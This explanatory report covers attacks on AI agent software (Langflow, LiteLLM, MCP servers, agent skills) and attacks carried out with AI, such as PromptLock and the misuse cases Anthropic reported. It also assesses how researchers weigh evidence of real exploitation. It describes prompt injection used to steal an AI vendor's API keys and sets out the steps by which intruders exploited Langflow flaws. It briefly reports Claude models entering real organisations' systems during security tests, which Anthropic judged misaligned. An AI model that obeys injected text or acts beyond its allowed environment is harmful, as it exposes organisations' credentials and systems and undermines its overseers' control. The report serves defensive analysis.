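# Attacks on AI agent software and attacks carried out with AI: what has been observed in the wild

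## What is AI agent software, and what counts as an attack on it or with it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or sending messages, through tools provided by its owner. Developers build and run agents with supporting software called agent tooling: frameworks, gateways, connectors, downloadable skills and coding assistants. Attackers now break into this tooling. They also use AI models and agents to attack organisations, including some that run no AI.

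### One agent, part by part

An AI agent can sort a company's customer support tickets and look up the accounts they concern. This example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance describes such an agent as a language model connected to tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. The model reads a ticket and picks a tool, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as more text, which it uses to choose the next step. These steps can run without a person approving them.

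The company's developers would probably use a framework that supplies that loop rather than write it themselves. A popular one is Langflow, in which a developer connects components on a screen. The framework runs on a server and holds the agent's design and, very often, the passwords and keys the agent needs. An intruder who gains control of that server can run programs on it, read those secrets and alter what the agent does.

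The agent also needs a model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access by the request and identify each customer by an API key, a secret string that the customer's program sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can spend the customer's money. A business with many applications and several model suppliers therefore tends to use a gateway, which is software that holds the keys and passes each application's requests to the right model. LiteLLM, which its maker describes as the most widely used open-source gateway, connects to more than 100 model providers. It gives each person or application a "virtual key" with its own budget and keeps the real keys inside the gateway, so an employee who leaks a virtual key exposes only that budget. But an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets the keys for every provider, as the internet-scanning company Censys (2026) points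 out. The attacker could probably also read the prompts and answers passing through it.

To look up an account, the agent needs access to the customer database. Developers used to write a separate connection for every data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard announced in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* in late 2024, replaced those with a common connector called an MCP server. The server can offer an agent tools (functions to call, such as a database query), resources (data to read, such as a configuration file) and prompts (ready-made templates). An intruder who reaches the server can do anything its tools allow, and the protocol does not require the server to check the caller's identity.

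Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet on April 28, 2026. Judging by the names of their tools, 1,056 offered database queries and 687 offered control of the underlying system, such as running commands. About 90 advertised a tool whose name amounted to "run a command". Censys read the lists of tools but never tried one, so the tool counts reflect only what the servers advertised. Some of the servers may be connected to nothing of value, and one that appeared to hold a corporation's production keys was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to record what attackers do.

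The company may also want its agent to follow a house procedure for refunds, so it can install a skill, a folder of instructions that sometimes includes code. Anthropic devised the format. Under the Agent Skills standard, an agent at first loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled scripts if the task calls for them. A malicious skill can therefore cause harm through its code, its instructions, or both. What it can do depends on the agent's permissions, which can be very wide. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a skill for OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers, can run code, download further programs and send local files elsewhere.

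The framework, the gateway and many of the connectors depend on packages, which are bundles of other people's code that developers download from public repositories. Most Python software comes from a repository called PyPI. A package runs with the rights of the program that loads it, so an attacker who can insert code into a popular package gets those rights on every machine that installs the altered version. Attackers did this to LiteLLM in March 2026. A criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility for a series of compromises that included LiteLLM, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the group had planted a program that collected cloud keys and code-repository tokens from the machines where developers build their software.

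### Why this software attracts attackers

Agents appeal to attackers largely because a single break-in can yield so many credentials. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on flaws in OpenClaw, wrote that an intruder would gain the assistant's API keys, login tokens for other services, credentials for remote machines, open browser sessions and connected messaging accounts. An agent has these readily available because it needs them to do its job, whereas a thief would have to find them one by one on an ordinary office computer.

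Attackers can also misuse an agent's authority. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments in the agent's name. The agent routinely approves payments, so the logs look normal and nobody investigates. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program to use its greater ones.

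Agent tooling also runs code by design. A web shop has a defect if a stranger can make its server run a program, but a framework or coding assistant is meant to run programs that a model or a user has just written. Its developers have the harder task of deciding whose programs it should run.

Much of this software can be reached from the open internet, sometimes against its makers' intentions. OpenClaw's designers meant it to run locally or behind a protective connection, yet Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted more than 21,000 publicly reachable copies on January 31, 2026. Across 43 kinds of AI tool, Censys found about 183,000 reachable internet addresses in October 2025 and over 294,000 about nine months later. In the same period, exposed Langflow installations grew by 169% and LiteLLM installations by 97%. Some of these installations surely have passwords and current patches,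 but people are looking for the ones that don't. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small, low-traffic web host and found strangers probing it for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials. The host was of no special interest, which suggests that the probing is indiscriminate, but this is not evidence that any of the probes led to a break-in.

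### Flaws, tricks and the stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a mistake in the design, code or set-up of software that lets someone do what its owner never meant to allow. The CVE Program gives publicly reported vulnerabilities identifiers, known as CVEs, so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-42208 is a flaw in LiteLLM that lets an outsider inject their own commands into the gateway's database without logging in. Most CVEs also receive a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS scheme. Flaws that allow remote code execution are among the worst, because an attacker can use them to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. If such a flaw is "unauthenticated", the attacker does not need an account.

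A high severity score describes how bad a flaw could be, but showing that attackers have used it against real systems takes separate evidence. For example, Censys counted 18 CVEs for Langflow between 2024 and 2026, 14 of which scored above 8.0. Only four appear in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers have used.

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. This requires no coding mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox and downloads malware because an incoming email contained instructions to do so. For the support agent, the obvious place to put such text would be a ticket. The attack is hard to prevent because the model receives its owner's instructions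 and a stranger's message both as text, and has to infer which is which. The model's developer can train it to do this better, and the agent's owner can limit what it may do, but neither can simply stop it from reading tickets.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust, as with the altered LiteLLM package. Attackers can also publish a tool under a name close to that of a well-known one, so that someone picks it by mistake. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical supply-chain attack on the support agent. The company adds another firm's scheduling component without checking what it can access, and an attacker compromises that component. The agent checked permissions only once, at start-up, and continues to rely on them. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

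Security researchers commonly describe intrusions using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. It divides an intrusion into stages, though real intruders skip some and return to others. In Palo Alto Networks' list, the stages begin with reconnaissance (studying the target) and resource development (acquiring servers, accounts and tools). Initial access means getting into the target's systems, execution means running the attacker's code, persistence means keeping access after a restart or a change of password, and privilege escalation means gaining greater rights than the initial access gave. Defence evasion covered both hiding from defenders and disabling their tools until April 2026, when MITRE split it into stealth and defence impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). The later stages are credential access (stealing passwords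 and keys), discovery (learning what else is on the network), lateral movement to other machines, collection of data, command and control (communicating with the compromised machines), exfiltration (copying the data out) and impact, such as destroying or encrypting files.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, carried out several of the stages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left inside. Such keys gave the operator initial access in most of their confirmed break-ins. In another intrusion, the affiliates used a single stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, then copied internal databases.

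### AI as target and AI as tool

Google Threat Intelligence Group usefully sorts its findings under two headings, "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". AI is the target when someone attacks a gateway, a connector, a skill or an agent, even if they use conventional methods. AI is the tool when an attacker uses a model to study a victim, find a flaw, write malware or run part of the intrusion, whatever software the victim uses. Google says that the leading models themselves remain very hard to compromise and that attackers target the software around them. Google sells one of those models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the cases it describes, such as LiteLLM and the OpenClaw skills, are consistent with the claim.

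A single operation can include both an attack on AI software and attacks carried out with AI. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, tracked as GTG-50020, who had previously stolen data from hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The actor used prompt injection against an AI vendor's automated software-evaluation system to obtain the credentials it held, including the vendor's API keys for several model providers. The actor then switched to the stolen keys to run the AI models used in further attacks on the same vendor and on unrelated organisations. A later campaign run from the same infrastructure targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic does not name the vendor, and its account rests largely on provider telemetry (an AI company's records of how its models were used), which outsiders cannot inspect.

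One group of events from 2026 falls outside both headings because no hostile actor was behind them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents, and the company added a fourth in September. In all four, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic (2026) first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure but now judges the models' behaviour misaligned.

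## How do researchers tell an observed attack from a demonstration?

Security companies and journalists use the word "attack" for both demonstrations and real attacks. A researcher who takes over a test copy of Langflow in a laboratory has demonstrated an attack, while a criminal who takes over a company's Langflow server has carried one out, possibly with the same code. The difference is whether someone used the code on a system without its owner's permission. Researchers can't learn that from the code alone, so they need other evidence, and some kinds are much stronger than others.

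### From a reported flaw to an established harm

A typical case starts when someone reports a flaw and an organisation authorised to issue CVEs gives it an identifier. This requires little proof. According to CISA's guide to its KEV catalog, *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a published CVE record needs only the identifier, a description and at least one public reference. The flaw may turn out to be very hard to exploit.

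The case becomes stronger when someone publishes a proof of concept and other people get it to work on a test copy of the software. They need to test it because much of the published code is worthless. VulnCheck (2026), a security company that collects exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), tracked more than 14,000 of them for over 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025. It attributed part of that year's increase to AI-written code, much of which was fake or did not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how a VulnCheck team reviews such code. The team most often rejects repositories because they contain no exploit.

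A working proof of concept helps attackers, who can be quick to use it. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites a news report of a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that, among attacks for which a proof of concept was public, 88% began within 48 hours of its publication. That figure covers only attacks that took place, so it does not show that most proofs of concept lead to attacks.

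Next, strangers may start scanning for machines running the flawed software. Server logs record these scans as requests for the software's version number or for a page that it normally provides. The probes that Santander Pelaez logged were of this kind. Scanning alone does not even establish hostile intent, since companies such as Censys scan the internet to count exposed machines.

In an exploitation attempt, the request carries code or commands that would work on a vulnerable machine. Researchers recognise such attempts by comparing the recorded request with known exploits. To confirm an intrusion, they need evidence from the target's systems, such as a program the attacker ran, an account the attacker created or a login with a stolen key. An attempt against a machine running the flawed version of the software makes an intrusion likely, but a firewall may have stopped the request.

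Damage is often the hardest part to establish. Some damage leaves clear evidence, such as encrypted disks, a bill for model use that the customer never made, or the victim's files on a criminal forum. But an intruder who only read data may leave little trace. A company that announces a break-in may truthfully say it has "no evidence" that data was taken and still not know whether any was.

These steps mainly rank evidence, and real cases do not always follow them in order. With a zero-day, the intrusion comes before the report and may be how the maker learns of the flaw.

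### What CISA counts as exploitation

CISA has had to turn these distinctions into rules because US federal agencies must act on what it lists. It adds a flaw to the KEV catalog only if the flaw has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that attackers have actively exploited it, and users have a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. CISA repeated these requirements in June 2026.

CISA defines active exploitation as someone running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, intending to succeed. How easy a flaw is to exploit doesn't affect whether CISA counts it as actively exploited. CISA says that scanning, security research on an exploit, and proofs of concept, including public ones, don't count.

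CISA counts failed attempts as active exploitation, including when an attacker sends exploit code to a honeypot or a machine that is not vulnerable. Even if the code runs successfully on a honeypot, CISA classes the event as an attempt, because the attacker gets no information from a real target. A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that somebody tried to exploit the vulnerability, but the entry alone doesn't show whether anybody succeeded.

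The other two requirements, a CVE number and a remedy that CISA can recommend, keep some real attacks off the list. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates found keys inside Android apps and could use them without exploiting a flaw that had a CVE. Prompt injection often doesn't involve such a flaw either. CISA also doesn't list a flaw until it can recommend a remedy, even if many people are exploiting it.

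Jericho (2024), in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts*, argued that CISA takes so long to investigate that its catalog lags behind mass exploitation of some flaws, which puts organisations that rely on it at a disadvantage. Jericho would accept less evidence, reasoning that if a company has hundreds of sensors around the world and most of them receive the same exploit code, attackers are clearly trying to use the flaw, even if no one can name a victim. CISA's written definition already covers attempts, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about how much checking should come before a listing. CISA does use this kind of evidence. According to SecurityWeek, it buys threat-intelligence subscriptions that include honeypot detections and malware sightings, and adds a flaw if it finds the information reliable.

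A directive that CISA (2026) issued on June 10 now has agencies set patching deadlines by whether a flaw is in the catalog, whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. Cornelißen notes that in the most serious cases agencies have three days to patch and must also check the system for signs that an intruder got in before the patch. Only such a check can show that attackers used the flaw against that agency, because the catalog records only that they used it somewhere.

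MITRE's ATLAS, a companion to ATT&CK that covers attacks on AI systems, uses a simpler division. It sorts case studies into incidents, which involve real attackers, and exercises, in which researchers or hired testers show what an attacker could do. These labels help anyone counting cases, because an exercise can have a detailed write-up and a frightening result without having had a victim. An incident may still rest on thin evidence, so the reader has to look at the case itself. MITRE has also been working on how to record the maturity of each technique.

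### What each kind of evidence can show

No single source of evidence covers every step from flaw to harm.

| Evidence | What researchers can learn from it | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Which flaws people are trying to exploit, when and how often | Whether any real system fell |
| Incident response, in which investigators examine a victim's systems | That an intruder got in, by what route and often what they took | What happened where logs are missing, or to victims who never noticed |
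| Provider telemetry | What an attacker asked a model to do, and what the model returned | Anything done with another company's models or on the attacker's own hardware |
| Malware samples | What a program is built to do, including any prompts stored inside it | Whether anyone used it against a victim |
| Package-registry records | Which account published which version, when, and roughly how often people and machines downloaded it | How many downloads led to an infection |
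| Web crawls | How many installations strangers can reach | Whether anyone has attacked them |
| Attackers' own claims | Possible victims and culprits, sometimes with a sample of stolen data | Whether the unsupported parts are true |

Honeypots produce the largest numbers and have the best-documented blind spots. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, compares the Shadowserver Foundation's honeypot records with catalogues of exploited flaws. The honeypots had recorded only a quarter of those flaws, including 45% of those in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems and none in Apple products. This is probably because a honeypot records only connections made to it over the internet, whereas attackers often exploit an operating system through a file that somebody opens, or after they are already inside. The same limit applies to agent tooling. A decoy gateway can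 record an attack on gateways, but not a malicious skill that a user chose to install or an instruction hidden in a support ticket.

Incident response provides the most convincing evidence of an intrusion, but outsiders see little of it. Victims usually pay for the work and decide what to publish, and those who can afford it are probably not typical. Through its telemetry, an AI company can see every command its model proposed to an attacker, and perhaps the output from the victim's machine, but it may not know whether the data was genuine or what the attacker did after closing the session.

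Researchers can be more confident when two independent sources agree. TeamPCP's claim of responsibility for the LiteLLM compromise would be weak evidence by itself, since criminal groups gain customers and bargaining power from a reputation. But investigators also had the altered package. The package is evidence of what the attackers tried to collect and the claim is evidence of who they were, though neither shows how many companies lost keys.

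Most of this evidence comes from businesses with products to sell, which can affect what they choose to announce and how they word it. The evidence is still worth considering because these businesses are often the only ones with the data.

### Did an attack happen, and was AI used in it?

Reports about AI and crime often merge the questions of whether an attack happened and whether it used AI, which need separate evidence. Investigators may be sure that a company's data was stolen but can only guess whether the thief used a language model. In other cases, they may have a program that plainly uses a model, with no sign that anyone was attacked with it.

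The best evidence that someone used AI in an attack is a record of their exchange with a model, such as a provider's logs, which also include the time and the account. Prompts recovered from malware or from an attacker's server are nearly as good. They show that the author meant a model to do part of the work, though an investigator may still have to run the program to find out whether the model would comply.

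Network traffic from a victim's machine to a model is weaker evidence, because much ordinary software now makes the same connections. The traffic can also be light. When researchers at New York University monitored AI-driven ransomware they had built, it exchanged less than 30 kilobytes a second with the model.

Code style is the weakest evidence that an attacker used AI. Analysts may suspect a model when they see long explanatory comments, very regular structure or a reference to something that does not exist. Researchers have attributed at least one exploit to AI from such signs. But some people write code that way, and an attacker can easily tidy up a model's output or copy code from someone else who used one. Even if the inference is right, it shows only that a model wrote some of the code. The attacker may have chosen the target, broken in and stolen the data without AI.

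### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that its researchers had found Windows and Linux versions of an unknown program, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files so that many antivirus products can check them. According to ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), the program contained fixed prompts for gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and run. The model replied with short scripts, which the program then ran to list a computer's files, inspect them, copy some off the machine and encrypt them.

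The prompts in the file showed that PromptLock used AI, but from the beginning there was no evidence of an attack. In its press release of August 27, ESET (2025) said that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, all ESET knew about the file's origin was that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

The program came from a research team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Md Raz, a doctoral student there, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the upload did not clearly mark the file as academic work. Nothing inside the program identified it as research either, because a faithful prototype of ransomware behaves like real ransomware. VirusTotal probably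 added to the confusion, since real malware turns up there every day. But anyone can upload a file to the site, so a file's presence there does not show that criminals are spreading it.

Headlines and retellings added to the confusion. The phrase "first known AI-powered ransomware" describes a technique, but many readers probably took it as news of a crime. CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed a discovery "in the wild". iTnews wrote that ESET had judged the files to be functional ransomware by malicious actors, which does not match ESET's own release. Raz thought the coverage was so widespread because of the "in the wild" label, and was pleased that people had started to discuss defences.

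The NYU team that created PromptLock recognised its work and contacted ESET, which added a note to its article on September 3. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned the truth two days after the announcement, so some days may have passed before the note appeared. Further study of the file would probably not have shown whether it was an attack or a demonstration. If the team had kept quiet, PromptLock might still be listed as criminal malware by an unknown author.

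ESET maintained that its findings remained valid and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible as a description of how the program works. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, more clearly describes the program as a proof of concept that had caused no actual harm.

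### What the New York University team demonstrated

*Ransomware 3.0*, the paper behind PromptLock, describes a careful experiment with a narrower result than the news coverage implied. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could run a ransomware attack, from the first look at a computer to the ransom note, with no person involved. They built a program that passes the work to a model in four phases: survey the machine, find the valuable files, act on them and write to the victim. They ran it in an isolated environment on three simulated targets (a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller), each with ten sensitive files planted among harmless ones.

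They used two versions of OpenAI's downloadable model, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both found 98% of the files. The smaller version then picked out 63% of the sensitive ones and the larger 69%, but on the industrial controller these figures fell to 38% and 48%. The researchers suggest that an important configuration file is harder to recognise than a private document. Both versions almost always chose the kind of attack the researchers thought suited the machine. The smaller version carried it out on 90% of the files it had selected, and the larger on 96%.

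The smaller model's encryption code ran in eight cases and was correct in only one. The larger model made no such errors, but in one closely monitored run it refused to extract personal information, and the ransom note contained no personal details. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge, and would have cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices.

These results are good evidence that a model could do this part of the work in 2025, but the test left out most of what makes a real intrusion difficult. Raz and colleagues assumed that the program was already on the victim's machine (after the stage ATT&CK calls initial access) and could reach a model over the internet. The program did not try to gain higher privileges, survive a restart, evade security software or spread to other computers (lateral movement in ATT&CK), and nobody negotiated a ransom.

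The paper also states that the team released no usable ransomware samples. That is hard to reconcile with the upload to VirusTotal, where ESET collected seven samples. Raz told CyberScoop that the team had held back many other materials, including scripts and the program's requests to the model, because attackers might use them.

In the same month, Anthropic announced that a criminal had used its Claude models in a campaign of theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, according to CyberScoop. Unlike PromptLock, this case involved real targets. The evidence that AI took part came from Anthropic, so outsiders had to take much of its account on trust, whereas they could examine PromptLock's code.

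### How often attackers exploit a reported flaw

Demonstrations and bare reports greatly outnumber known attacks, so a reader who knows nothing else about a new flaw should assume a low chance that it has been used in an attack. Cornelißen reports that on November 13, 2026, VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs published so far that year and 1,363 entries for the year in its own catalogue of exploited flaws, which is separate from CISA's. The second figure is 1.36% of the first, or about one in 74. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 CVEs the next morning, which would make the share 1.40%.

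Attackers are more likely to have used a flaw if it has a public exploit, but they had not used most such flaws from 2025. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 CVEs that year. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 1% of that year's flaws, about 480, by the end of December, and it had tracked exploits for more than 10,000. Even if all 480 were among those, attackers had used fewer than one in twenty of the flaws with an exploit.

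The 1.4% may be too high, because the 1,363 entries may include flaws from earlier years. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, equal to 1.8% of that year's CVEs. Roughly half of them were older, so 1.8% is nearly twice the true share for flaws published that year. The 1,363 is also hard to reconcile with the figure from Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's catalogue with three others and counted 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of 2026. Reaching 1,363 would have taken another 689 in about ten weeks, so the two counts probably follow different rules.

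Attackers have also had little time to exploit recent flaws. VulnCheck puts the median delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Many flaws published in October will therefore appear unexploited in November but be listed in the catalogue by spring.

The total number of CVEs is a poor measure of danger. It has grown partly because people now search old code with AI and because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers. Zero Day Clock therefore does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the total number of CVEs. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's research unit in which CVEs rose by 105% in a year and additions to CISA's catalog rose by 37%. On those numbers the exploited share fell by about a third, whereas VulnCheck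 describes the share in its own data as stable. A falling share would not mean that attackers had slowed down. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in the two previous years.

The figure also depends on who is counting, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives a far lower one. Google found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on the study. The 141 flaws equal about one in 400 of the 57,883 CVEs that Zero Day Clock recorded over the same eight months. Google's exclusion of older flaws must explain part of the gap, and a narrower view of what counts as exploitation probably explains another part.

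Exploitation rates also vary widely between flaws. Attackers exploit about 2.7% of flaws with a "critical" severity score and 0.92% of those with a "high" one within 90 days, according to Zero Day Clock. Yet 61% of the flaws they exploited scored below critical, because there are so many more of those. Langflow's rate is well above average, judging by its entries in CISA's catalog. Flaws found with AI seem to be exploited at an ordinary rate, since VulnCheck could confirm exploitation of 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%.

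Finally, the percentage is a share of flaws, not a count of victims. A flaw that attackers tried only on a few honeypots would count the same as one they used to enter hundreds of companies. The percentage leaves out break-ins that involve no CVE, such as those made with a stolen API key.

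## How have attackers broken into servers that build and run agents?

Most of the known break-ins have been technically simple. An attacker finds a server that anyone on the internet can reach and sends it code, which the server runs without requiring a password. The best-documented case is Langflow, a drag-and-drop framework for building agents. By the end of August 2026, VulnCheck had reported attackers exploiting 13 Langflow flaws, 12 of them for the first time that year. Most of the evidence comes from decoy servers, so researchers know a good deal about the attackers' methods but very little about their victims.

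### Why attackers want Langflow servers

Developers, data scientists and product managers use Langflow to build working agents quickly, such as one that answers questions from a company's private documents. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the software company DataStax bought Langflow's maker in 2024, and IBM bought DataStax in early 2025. The code is open source, so anyone can run a copy.

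Attackers mainly want the keys, which they can resell or use to get into the connected systems. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) points out that people often put these keys directly into an agent's components. The server's processing power is also valuable, at least for mining cryptocurrency.

Langflow's design encourages people to put it on the internet. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity note in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a VulnCheck article, that it can provide a shareable page where outsiders chat with an agent without installing anything or having an API key. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told The Stack that Langflow ships with its login switched off. He said teams put such servers on public addresses to show a stakeholder a demo, and afterwards nobody was responsible for patching them.

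### The first two days of CVE-2026-33017

Langflow lets users make an agent public so that anyone can run it without an account. A flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-33017, let anyone send a request with a new design for the agent containing Python code, which Langflow then ran on the server without a sandbox.

The advisory about the flaw appeared on GitHub, the code-sharing site, at 20:05 UTC on March 17, 2026. Within hours, researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig put vulnerable copies of Langflow online as honeypots, using several cloud providers and regions. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attempt to exploit them came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published a proof of concept on GitHub by then. Sysdig concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which included the flaw's location and the way to inject code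 through it.

Over the first 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four of them sent the same harmless test, which made the server report the account it was running under. The requests looked like they came from nuclei, a widely used scanning program. Its public collection had no test for this flaw, so someone had probably written one privately. Sysdig thinks one operator was behind all four addresses.

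The attacks from the other two addresses went further. One intruder listed the server's folders and user accounts, then tried to download a second program from a machine prepared in advance. Just under 25 hours after the advisory, the other copied the server's environment variables, the settings in which people who run Langflow usually keep API keys and database passwords, then searched for databases and configuration files. Both sent what they found to the same server, so they too may have been one person, and the six addresses could belong to as few as two attackers.

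Sysdig wrote in its headline that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", but the machines it described were its own decoys. Its observations are good evidence of how quickly attackers had a working exploit and what they wanted, but no evidence that a real company lost anything in those two days. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on March 25, a week after the first attempt. By late June, Clark wrote, attackers had exploited it thousands of times, stealing Amazon cloud keys in some cases and installing malicious software in others.

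### The series of exploited flaws

News reports give different counts of the Langflow flaws in CISA's catalog, partly because the number kept changing. CISA's entries, which public vulnerability databases reproduce, show six by late summer 2026. The first, CVE-2025-3248, was added on May 5, 2025, and the sixth, CVE-2026-9198, on August 4, 2026. CrowdSec, a company that pools attack records from many servers, also counts six in the August 27 version of the catalog in its report *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). Censys counted four, which matches the catalog between July 7 and July 21.

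VulnCheck's longer list counts something broader, and reporters have mixed the two. The Stack called CVE-2026-5027 the third Langflow flaw to be exploited in 2026, but it was the fifth by VulnCheck's dates.

| Flaw | What was wrong | VulnCheck reported exploitation | Published evidence | Entry in CISA's catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Strangers could use a function that checks code by running it | April 12, 2025 | Flodrix botnet infections, and intrusions into VulnCheck's decoys | May 5, 2025 |
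| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow did not properly check where a request came from | January 23, 2026 | Listings by VulnCheck and CISA | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Langflow could load code from a source it should not trust | February 14, 2026 | Listings by VulnCheck and CISA | July 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Strangers could add their own code when running a public agent | March 19, 2026 | Attempts on Sysdig's honeypots from March 18 | March 25, 2026 |
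| CVE-2026-5027 | An attacker could save an uploaded file anywhere on the server | June 8, 2026 | An intrusion into a VulnCheck decoy | None as of August 27 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | One user could run another user's agent | June 26, 2026 | Two requests from one operator, seen by Clark | July 7, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Langflow gave an administrator's login to anyone who asked, which opened the code-checking function | August 4, 2026 | CISA's listing | August 4, 2026 |
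| CVE-2026-0768 | The code-checking function ran a stranger's code | August 29, 2026 | Over 360 attempts on VulnCheck's decoys | None when the attacks began |

Three of these eight flaws involve the same function, so the number of CVEs overstates the number of separate mistakes. Langflow lets users write their own components in Python and can check that the code is valid. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* explains that it does this by running the code. The maintainers fixed CVE-2025-3248 in version 1.3.0, but the function was still unsafe. CVE-2026-0768 affected version 1.4.2, and CVE-2026-9198 affected default installations as late as 1.10.0.

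Attackers have kept using the oldest flaw. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that they were using it to install Flodrix, malware that adds a machine to a botnet that floods other systems with traffic. In November 2026, 19 months after the flaw became public, someone used it against a VulnCheck decoy to look for AI providers' keys, according to social media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page that tracks the flaw.

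The evidence behind some entries is thin. Clark saw one operator exploit CVE-2026-55255 on June 25, which Sysdig believes was the flaw's first use. The flaw lets a user run someone else's agent if they have its identification number, which is too long to guess. The operator got some of these numbers from a list that the server gave out, then ran agents and asked for their API keys. This took two requests. The operator spent far more effort on CVE-2026-33017, trying about five times to download a second program that never arrived. Clark took the blind repetition as a sign of an ordinary script and found no evidence that a language model was involved.

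CISA listed the flaw twelve days later and attached Sysdig's report to the official record, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. CISA may have had other evidence, but the published evidence for this entry consists of those two requests.

The same episode shows that attackers do not always prefer the flaw with the higher severity score. Sysdig gives CVE-2026-55255 a score of 9.9 and CVE-2026-33017 a score of 9.3, yet attackers strongly preferred CVE-2026-33017. Clark explains that on a server with one owner, CVE-2026-55255 gives an intruder nothing that CVE-2026-33017 does not. It matters on a hosted service shared by many customers, where an intruder could use it to reach another customer's agents and credentials while appearing to make a normal request.

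Even less is public about CVE-2026-9198. CISA's entry doesn't describe the attacks, and VulnCheck's listing has the same date, so VulnCheck probably took it from CISA. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, a government alert, says only that attackers are "reportedly" exploiting the flaw and refers readers to CISA's catalog. These are probably not three independent reports of attacks.

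CVE-2026-0768, a flaw in Langflow, became public on January 9, 2026. VulnCheck first saw attackers exploit it on August 29, almost eight months later, compared with 20 hours in the March case. Again, no public proof of concept was known, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. The intruders looked for OpenAI and Amazon keys, Langflow's own secret key and ways to log in to the machine remotely. At first the traffic reached only decoys in Britain. Most of it came from Russia, though attackers often route their connections through other countries.

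### What intruders did once inside

VulnCheck's decoys are real, vulnerable copies of Langflow, so its researchers could follow intruders for weeks. Reiter and colleagues describe two.

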